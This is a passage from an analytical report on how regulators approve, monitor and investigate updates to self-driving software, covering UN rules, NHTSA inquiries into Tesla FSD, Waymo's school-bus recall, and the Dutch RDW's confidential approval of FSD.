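The company could retrain the network again, or it could narrow the claim. All three failures happened at night on unlit streets. If the company bars the car from those streets after dark, 3,200 encounters without a failure remain, and the upper bound is 0.094%, just inside the limit. However, the company would be choosing this restriction after seeing where the failures happened, and excluding those places always leaves a perfect record. Engineers should therefore test the narrower claim on new encounters. They must also show that the car can reliably avoid unlit streets after dark, which version 41 did not have to do.

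A company that releases a version every month will want to treat most of them as minor and skip some of this work. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences, so it would be safer to define a minor change by its measured effect, and to set that definition before testing. For example, a version might count as minor if it introduces no new failures that could injure someone and performs worse in fewer than 0.1% of scenarios in any category. The company should compare each version with the last one that an outside authority examined, because ten minor updates that each break just under 0.1% of scenarios could together break nearly 1%.

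### UN Regulation 156 and its identification numbers

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that approve vehicles before sale. An approval authority must certify the manufacturer's software update management system, which is a set of procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision about whether a change is minor, and the authority mainly checks the procedure behind that decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) summarises proposed, non-mandatory guidance on assessing an update's effect on compliance, documenting it and protecting wireless delivery.

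The regulation also introduced an identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so a car might have an R79SWIN for its steering and an R171SWIN for its driver assistance. Inspectors can read these numbers through the car's diagnostic port. Under the original rules, a number has to change only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number may therefore drive differently if one has received an update that the manufacturer considered irrelevant to the approval.

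The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions corresponding to each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software. An auditor with access to the register should be able to identify the exact software, but an owner cannot do so from the number alone.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted a revision of these rules in November 2025 with no votes against. The revision makes the number mandatory for updates made after a car is registered. GlobalAutoRegs adds that manufacturers may apply for separate approvals for software in registered cars and in new ones. Separate approvals would help if, for example, a company fitted a better camera to new cars while still updating the old ones, since test results from one camera may not apply to the other.

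GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a further proposal that would require manufacturers to inform technical services, which test vehicles for approval authorities, about any hardware and software that influences performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, a UN working group is also developing a numbering system for approval extensions that takes account of software updates. This could make it easier to trace which approval covered which software.

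Identification numbers and registers work only if software stays fixed between updates. If a car adjusted its network's weights while driving, a checksum taken in the morning might not match by the evening, and the safety case would no longer describe the network in the car. To sell such a car, a company would have to limit how far the weights could change and show that the car was safe anywhere within those limits, which nobody knows how to do for a large driving network.

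### The two UN instruments of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both have the same technical basis and apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. (A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted.) Tesla's supervised system is therefore outside their scope. UN Regulation No. 171 on driver control assistance covers supervised systems instead.

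Under the new rules, manufacturers must operate a safety management system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft GTR, explains that this system covers development, production and use on the road, and that auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the driving system itself poses no unreasonable risk. The case must describe the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. After release, manufacturers must monitor their systems and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis.

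Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities assess whether the simulation is credible and may ask for demonstrations or more tests. In June, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) listed a proposed amendment to the GTR that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For example, a manufacturer whose simulated cyclists always have lights would have to document that limitation.

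The instruments contain few fixed thresholds. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The driving system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, objects that nobody has defined how to measure that. In the worked example, the company chose the limit of 1 failure in 1,000. Another company could choose 1 in 100, and the authority would have to decide whether a careful human would do better.

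The two instruments take legal effect in different ways.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Where it matters | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicles before sale | A wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding in countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | A template for national rules |
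| Date | 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Adopted on 24 June 2026, but without force until a country writes it into its own law |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the rules' expected entry into force as about a month after adoption, which can't be right for the UN Regulation. The United Nations (2026) notice to the treaty's members, dated 30 July, gives them six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. Guidance on what evidence authorities should accept will come later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so authorities may receive their first applications without this guidance.

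Countries recognise one another's approvals, so cars can reach the roads of many countries after a weak assessment in one. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to authorities that grant one.

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of the GTR, and to notify the World Forum if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. China's representative described a national rule based on the draft GTR but more detailed, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types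 from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which include a safety management system and checks on virtual testing.

### What the car must record

Both instruments require a data storage system in the car, so that investigators can reconstruct what the driving system did. According to Sidley, it must record safety-related data, protect them against tampering and make them available in a standard format through an electronic interface. The manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data. For an end-to-end system, that should include the version's checksum, because without it an investigator might rerun the event on the wrong network.

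A proposed change from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the car to keep images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. At 50 km/h the car covers nearly 200 metres in those 14 seconds, so the images should be enough to show who had right of way, but they may not be enough to reproduce the network's decision. Tesla's Elluswamy considers 30 seconds of video a working minimum for driving, and a network that uses that much could have responded to something that left the cameras' view before the recording began.

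### Approval before release and self-certification

RDW's general manager of type approvals, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters in April 2026 that Tesla must check any software update to its system with RDW in advance. This is stricter than the usual procedure under Regulation 156, in which the manufacturer first decides which updates affect an approval. But a check could mean anything from reading a summary to testing for weeks, so the requirement alone is weak evidence that RDW examines each version closely.

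American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, but Inside Global Tech notes that no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. If an update changes how a car yields to cyclists but not its brakes or lights, the manufacturer may have no standard to certify the change against. NHTSA can investigate a defect, but only after the update has been installed in cars.

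The Alliance argues that reviewing a safety case before release amounts to type approval, and that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure for it. It suggests that NHTSA could instead require the documents by regulation and audit them. A company would have to write the record for version 42 but could release that version without waiting for a review. Investigators could see what the company knew at release, but the requirement would not stop a bad version from reaching the road.

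Self-certification does make it clear who is responsible. If a reviewer instead approves a safety case and the car later injures someone, the company can cite the approval in its defense. The Alliance complains that the GTR doesn't settle whether the reviewer is liable.

### Whether paperwork can replace scrutiny

A company can produce thousands of pages of documentation without making its car any safer. According to the Alliance, rules about procedures do not set a minimum level of safety, because the outcome depends on the judgment of the people who apply them, even with an outside reviewer. It would prefer objective performance requirements, but it quotes NHTSA's view that the data, methods and metrics for them "do not yet exist". Until they do, an authority that gave up safety cases would have little to put in their place.

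A safety case can also be too long to scrutinize. The British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) warned that a regulator might find it impractical to examine a full safety case, and described a shorter safety case report that would contain the necessary information. But the company submitting the report would decide what goes into it, so the regulator could also ask for the full case and trace a random sample of claims back to the raw test logs. If 20 of 400 claims lacked proper support, checking 30 at random would give the regulator about an 80% chance of finding at least one of them.

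An authority can also run its own tests. The draft GTR leaves this decision to each country, so some may rely on the manufacturer's results alone. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case, but the Alliance notes that it does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. These reviewers would know the system better than an outsider, but they would still work for a company that wants to release it.

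Engineers may leave known failures out of the record if they fear it will be used in court. The draft GTR includes an absolute rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. The Alliance warns that together these could create an unprecedented legal burden, and it wants to prevent courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. Legal protection would reduce engineers' fear, but it could also deprive injured people of evidence. One compromise would be to protect only the records of failures that a company had disclosed to the authority before release.

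### Whether prior approval delays safety fixes

The Alliance also argues that long reviews would keep safer software off the road, and that heavy documentation can freeze designs and slow releases. It says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. The Alliance represents the companies that would have to wait, but delay can also harm the public. If a fleet drives 12 million km a month with a fault that injures one person every 2 million km, six people would be injured during a month-long review of the repair.

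Releasing the update without review can also injure people. Suppose 5% of updates introduce a serious new fault, each such fault injures 60 people before the company withdraws the version, and a review would catch half of these faults. Each review then prevents 1.5 injuries on average. On these invented figures, delaying the urgent repair for a month's review would cause more injuries than it prevents. The same review would be slightly better than none for a routine update that prevents one injury a month.

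The company can often avoid this choice by restricting the faulty system until the repair is ready. It can switch off a supervised system, leaving owners to drive themselves, or keep its robotaxis away from the junctions where they fail. Customers then lose some convenience and the company loses some revenue, but the fault no longer injures anyone. This won't work if the fault affects something the car always needs, such as its emergency braking. In those cases an authority could let the company release the repair immediately to a small part of the fleet, require the full record within two weeks and order the company to restore the old version if the evidence proved inadequate.

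## Monitoring the system and investigating failures after release

Once a version is on the road, a regulator learns about its failures from crash reports, complaints, news stories and whatever the company hands over. By the time an inquiry is under way, the company may have replaced the version that failed. The investigator then has to find out why the old version failed and whether the cars now on the road still have the fault.

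### What American companies must report

The main American rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which covers both driverless and supervised systems. A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before, so it can't leave out a crash just because the driver took over at the last moment. The company must report within five days any crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

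The five-day reporting period starts when the company learns of the crash. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, Waymo notified NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). A robotaxi company owns its cars and hears about most crashes quickly, but a company that sells cars to the public may learn of them later. Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. NHTSA's account does not include the date Tesla learned of the crash.

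The reports have other weaknesses. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes listed supervised systems as driverless and driverless systems as supervised. An earlier edition of the order let a company withhold the system's version from the public, though not from the agency, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Crash rates also can't be calculated without the distance driven, and NHTSA has had to ask Tesla separately for how far its cars drive each month.

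### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

FSD relies on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. Its degradation detection system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced the system through a software update in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into these warnings on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them a Model Y killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754 (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*).

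Tesla was changing the software before and during the inquiry. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. In April 2025 Tesla announced that a new method, "direct photon-counting", had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Seventeen months into the inquiry, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

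The agency was still concerned about the detection system, both as first deployed and as later updated. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The evidence against the updated system is weaker than the evidence against the original. It rests partly on Tesla's own analysis, which found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Even if it had prevented all three, six would remain. But nine crashes are far too few to measure how much an update helps. There may also have been more crashes, since Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting.

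In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the FSD version and firmware in each crashed car, and whether the car had either of two named updates. For every relevant change, it asked for the reason, the reduction in crashes Tesla expected and the actual reduction. It also asked for details of anything Tesla might release in the next 120 days.

NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often used "regressions" as a measure of performance. It asked how Tesla defined the term and whether the definition had changed, since a company could count fewer regressions by narrowing the definition.

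Some of the questions concern changes outside the driving network. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The car would drive as before, but a driver might take longer to notice that they needed to intervene. NHTSA asked what studies Tesla had done on these changes. It also asked how well Tesla thought owners' expectations matched what the system can do in poor visibility. It listed public statements that might have shaped those expectations, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

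The agency also asks about updates that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking. It needs the full set of counts to assess them. For example, suppose a detection system operates on 1,000 stretches of road where the cameras are impaired and 100,000 where they are not.

| Setting | Impaired stretches detected | Impaired stretches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 950 | 50 | 2,000 |
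| Less sensitive | 700 | 300 | 200 |

A company that switched from the sensitive setting to the less sensitive one could truthfully announce 90% fewer false alarms. Drivers would probably welcome the change, although the system would miss six times as many dangerous stretches.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision since then.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

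On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into FSD breaking traffic laws. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and covers about 2.88 million vehicles. In six of the crashes the car entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, crossing double yellow lines or trying to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

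FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so NHTSA focused on whether the car gives the driver enough warning to step in. A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to expect the car to start moving.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. A local repair, such as correcting the map, could leave the neural network unchanged. A test at that junction would then show an improvement, but similar junctions elsewhere might be as dangerous as before.

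By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints (up from 44), 14 crash reports (up from 11) and 4 media reports (up from 3). Publicity may account for some of the new complaints. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer detailed questions about each incident. This inquiry, too, seems not to have led to a published decision yet.

### Reconstructing a crash without a rule to inspect

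For each crash in the red-light inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system perceived, the path it planned, what it showed the driver and what the driver did. Part of such a timeline for an invented crash might look like this.

| Seconds before impact | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| 12.0 | The car stops at a red light, and the display shows red |
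| 4.0 | A car in the next lane sets off; FSD's traffic-light output changes to green, but the video still shows red |
| 3.6 | The planned path now crosses the junction |
| 3.2 | The car sets off |
| 0.9 | The driver brakes |
| 0.0 | A crossing vehicle hits the car |

If the planner followed a written rule to go on green, the wrong reading at 4.0 seconds would explain why the car set off. In an end-to-end network, the driving path may not depend on the decoded traffic-light output, and the network may instead have learned to set off when an adjacent car does.

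To find out why a car wrongly set off at a junction, engineers can rerun the software version it was using on the recorded sensor data. If the car sets off again, they can run a counterfactual test by removing the neighbouring car from the images. If the car now stays put, the neighbouring car's presence led it to set off. To check the repair, engineers can run the version currently on the road on the same recording and on variants from other junctions.

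Engineers doing such a rerun need the exact software and map versions that were in the car at the time. NHTSA asked for the vehicle software, the FSD version and the map version separately.

Even a perfect rerun would explain only the car's part in the crash. The driver in the example braked 2.3 seconds after the car set off, and NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. NHTSA did not ask for a copy of the network in either letter. It asked for logs, videos, pictures of the planned path and Tesla's view of the cause, so Tesla would have to do any rerun. An agency without the means to run the network could at least choose the edits and watch the results.

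### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the robotaxi to clear the way.

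This was a regression, since the older feature had not caused the behaviour before. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

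Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, when the cars already had the new software. In a recall of this kind, the company formally declares a safety defect and explains how it has fixed it or will fix it, and nobody has to take a car to a garage. The filing creates a public record of the affected versions, the cause and the date of the repair, which outsiders can use to check what happens next.

The school district in Austin, Texas, could check Waymo's repair because its buses carry cameras. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the repair, but that can't explain the later cases. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass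 School Buses*, reports that Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but the total had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest violation on 12 January.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed that violation from video, and its preliminary account shows a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty robotaxi stopped first, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

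The November repair may therefore have worked as designed, even though the violations continued. It stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the way, but it could not correct a person's wrong answer. The two failures looked identical to the district. A regulator who only counted violations would conclude that the repair had failed, while testing only the repaired function might lead a regulator to think the problem was over.

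Waymo argued that its cars were already better than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. He may be right, but to compare the two, we would need to know how many school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered in Austin.

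On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after the repair was supposedly complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

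That is fairly good evidence that whatever Waymo changed around March helped, but it is not evidence that the November repair did. CBS News counted at least four Austin violations in the two months after the November update, or about two a month. At that rate, we would expect about ten in the five or so months of school between March and November, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that police issued citations as readily.

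Waymo has sometimes had to recall cars before it had new software for them. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of cars that might drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. A month later, NHTSA described a similar recall of cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, with Waymo restricting freeway driving in the meantime. In November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

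### Monthly reports to the Dutch authority

An American inquiry usually starts after something has gone wrong. In the Netherlands, RDW asks Tesla for monthly reports on FSD Supervised, so that it can act on a worsening trend before there is a serious crash to investigate. (The new UN rules will require continuous monitoring too, but not of supervised systems.)

Tesla's Dutch fleet had only three collisions in its first two months, or 1.5 a month, which is too few to show such a trend quickly. Suppose RDW acted in any month with five or more collisions. Chance alone would produce such a month about 2% of the time, which means a 20% risk of at least one false alarm in a year. But if a new version doubled the collision rate, RDW would have only about an 18% chance of noticing in the first month.

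Takeovers would give a faster signal. If drivers take over once every 1,000 km, the 12 million km that the fleet drove in a month would include 12,000 takeovers. Chance would usually change the monthly count by only one or two hundred, so a 5% increase, or 600 extra takeovers, would be noticeable within a month. A decrease would be harder to interpret, because the car may have improved or its drivers may have stopped paying attention. Fewer takeovers and more emergency braking would be a reason to investigate.

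The figures should also be broken down by software version and type of road. Suppose an update that doubles the takeover rate reaches half the cars halfway through a month. The new version then accounts for only a quarter of the month's distance, so the overall rate rises by 25%, and a shift towards motorway driving could hide even that increase. A sensible trigger would be a rise in takeovers per kilometre for one version, compared with the previous version on the same type of road.

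### The public road as a laboratory

Eriksson sees this reliance on monitoring as a way of coping with opacity without removing it. He studied Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's first approval framework for automated driving systems. It limits where such a system may drive and requires tests of the whole car's behaviour instead of its components. Testing extends to public roads, and surveillance continues after the car is on the market. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of an experiment that never ends. Uncertainty remains after approval, so authorities and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology.

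Some failures may be found only on the road. The violation of 12 January involved a bus, a queue of impatient drivers and a remote assistant in another state who misjudged the scene. Engineers could stage that combination on a test track once they knew about it, but they would have had little reason to think of it beforehand.

The reply is much weaker for the fault that appeared in September. Stopping for a school bus is an ordinary legal duty, and engineers could have tested the August release on a large set of encounters with stopped buses before deploying it. Either Waymo's tests did not include enough of these encounters or they failed to reproduce the behaviour. On-road monitoring then caught the fault only after children had encountered it, which should not have happened.

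Eriksson's criticism is also persuasive when the people exposed to the experiment have no say in it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while pupils were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. A regulator that accepts road testing as unavoidable could still impose such a restriction until monitoring shows that the repair works.

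## Deciding what the public may see

Austin's school district could check Waymo's repair because its own buses carried cameras. Most people have no such recordings and depend on what companies and regulators publish. In the Netherlands, RDW examined Tesla's FSD Supervised for 18 months and approved it, but won't publish the test results. This opacity comes from withholding the results rather than from how neural networks work. RDW may have excellent evidence, but the public can't check it.

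### Sorting information by reader and by reason

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what the information is, who needs it and what harm its release could do.

| Information | Who needs it | Best reason to withhold it | How to release it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses of the installed version | Drivers | None that outweighs their safety | A notice in the car and on a public page |
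| Description of a crash, with software version and conditions | Investigators, researchers, the public | Privacy | Remove names, exact times and addresses |
| Tests and failures in each situation | Regulators, researchers, the public | Gaming of tests | Publish results and pass limits, but not the exact scenarios |
| Network weights and training recordings | Regulators, investigators | Trade secrets, and the privacy of people filmed | Inspection at a secure site |
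| A way to blind or fool the cameras | Regulators, security researchers | Security | Publish it once the maker has repaired the fault |

One test for a trade secret is whether it would help a competitor build a better product. Network weights clearly would, but the number of times a car failed at a roundabout would not, because it reveals almost nothing about how the car works. Tesla itself has released pass rates from its European scenario tests, including the 98.9% for roundabouts. A poor result could hurt sales, but that is because customers would want to know about it.

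Testers have good reason to withhold the exact scenarios of future tests, because developers could tune their systems to pass them, but testers can still publish the results of completed tests.

Privacy matters most for video and crash descriptions. Removing a name may not be enough, because the road, the date and the model of car can together identify a driver in a small town. Researchers can usually work with less specific details, such as the type of road, the weather and the month.

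### The Dutch dispute

Tesla approached RDW in late 2024. TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026) explains that Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets one country provisionally approve a technology that existing rules don't properly cover and then ask the other members to accept it. RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026. It said strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but published no supporting data.

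RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, summed up its position in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*: "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." By O'Neill's standard, people need evidence to help them decide whether to trust RDW. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, asked for such evidence in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* and found RDW's claim of a safety benefit hard to reconcile with existing research.

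The dispute grew when journalists examined Tesla's American safety statistics. On 28 May, Reuters (2026) reported that 10 of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who had reviewed Tesla's methods for the agency called the figures misleading marketing. On 15 June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had also used the statistics when approaching European authorities. Tesla had linked to them in a letter to RDW in November 2024, and after the Dutch approval it sent Swedish regulators a slide presentation claiming that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

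Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans answered questions in parliament the next day. According to the transcript, Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, he accepted that the figures were open to question but said RDW had not based its decision on them. When the opposition member Habtamu de Hoop asked if anyone had independently verified RDW's research, Karremans said yes, because RDW had done it independently. That makes the research independent of Tesla, but it doesn't mean anyone else has checked it. Karremans refused to pause the approval or consult ETSC, and would not promise to share the research with parliament. He wanted to keep a technical judgement out of politics, which is reasonable, but parliament could read the results without taking over the decision.

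RDW then published a longer explanation, saying it had spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. It had also compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that didn't have it, and its data experts had reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW therefore used data from Tesla, but says it checked how Tesla had collected them. CNA reported that RDW had not relied on data submitted by Tesla, while NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) said it had relied on them in part. Both could be right if CNA was referring only to the American statistics.

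Comparing recent Teslas with recent Teslas is a sound choice, but hours, test runs and kilometres show how much work RDW did and don't measure how well the car performed. At the Dutch collision rate for manually driven Teslas, 1.8 million km would produce fewer than one collision on average, so RDW can't have reached its conclusion from collisions alone. It must have relied on other measures, and the public doesn't know which ones or what limits it set. In the longer explanation, RDW also called the system "at least as safe" as other driver assistance, a weaker claim than the one it made in April. RDW may only have chosen its words more carefully, but readers can't tell without the results.

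In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* described emails between Tesla and RDW. In April 2025, a Tesla representative asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could provide no more information until RDW clarified the matter. RDW replied that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and does not withhold information at Tesla's request. Authorities in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also refused to release data on FSD's testing or performance.

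The April email supports one serious argument for secrecy, that companies will tell a regulator less if they expect the public to read what they say. However, Tesla needed RDW's approval to switch the system on in Dutch cars, and an authority with that power can refuse approval if the company won't provide a document. The argument is stronger in the United States, where companies can release software without getting approval first.

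Norway's road authority gave a rare clue about the withheld Dutch data when it told Reuters that they differed from the statistics on Tesla's website. It also told drivers that the website's figures made the cars look safer. The difference supports RDW's statement that it did not rely on Tesla's published figures. It also means that the public can see only the more flattering figures, because the Dutch data remain confidential.

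### A vote on evidence that voters cannot read

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The voting committee meets in private, and TimesLIVE reports that RDW was to share further information with other authorities through a closed exchange system. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had discussed the request twice without voting, and that nearly a dozen countries had meanwhile approved the system nationally. The date of the next meeting moved twice without explanation. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described a vote on 15 December as only possible.

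National authorities can at least question RDW, and not all of them have agreed with it. In July, France's transport minister said the country would not approve the system as it stood, because of speeding and inadequate monitoring of drivers. Finland's authority said FSD often made safer decisions than a human, but doubted whether drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake. Afonso reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the system may exceed a speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h.

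So private scrutiny may have made the system safer, although the reports don't prove that France's objection caused the change. The public still can't tell whether anyone has resolved the concern about monitoring drivers. ETSC (2026) has urged ministers to withhold recognition until there is meaningful published evidence from real roads. It also notes that the Danish motoring association FDM did its own assessment and found a serious error in the system's behaviour. This shows that outsiders can contribute without the official data.

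### How Tesla's American comparison flatters the system

Tesla says that cars using FSD travel about seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. It earlier gave a figure of ten, which included cars using the simpler Autopilot system. Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off. For the average driver, it had used a broader federal count of all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla also compared its cars, which average 4.1 years old, with an American fleet that averages 12.8. Newer cars from most makers have features such as automatic emergency braking, so they would probably crash less often even without FSD.

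The invented figures below show how much these two choices can matter. In this example, the driving system has no effect on safety.

| Cars | Crashes with a tow truck, per 100 million km | Crashes with an airbag, per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| Average car, driven by a human | 30 | 10 |
| New car, driven by a human | 18 | 6 |
| New car, using the system | 18 | 6 |

A company that compares its cars' 6 airbag crashes with the average car's 30 towed crashes over the same distance can claim that its cars go five times as far between crashes. If it counts airbag crashes for both, the ratio falls to 10 / 6, or 1.7. If it also compares its new cars only with other new cars, the ratio falls to 1, which is the correct answer. Even if the system raised the number of airbag crashes in new cars from 6 to 10, the first comparison would make it look three times as safe as a human driver.

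The first choice had a large effect. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, recalculated Tesla's earlier figure for Reuters. When he used airbag crashes for both sides of the comparison, the ratio fell from ten to about three. He warned that this does not mean FSD is three times safer, because the other flaws remain. If the same correction applied to the current claim, the ratio would fall from seven to a little over two. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the effect of the cars' age.

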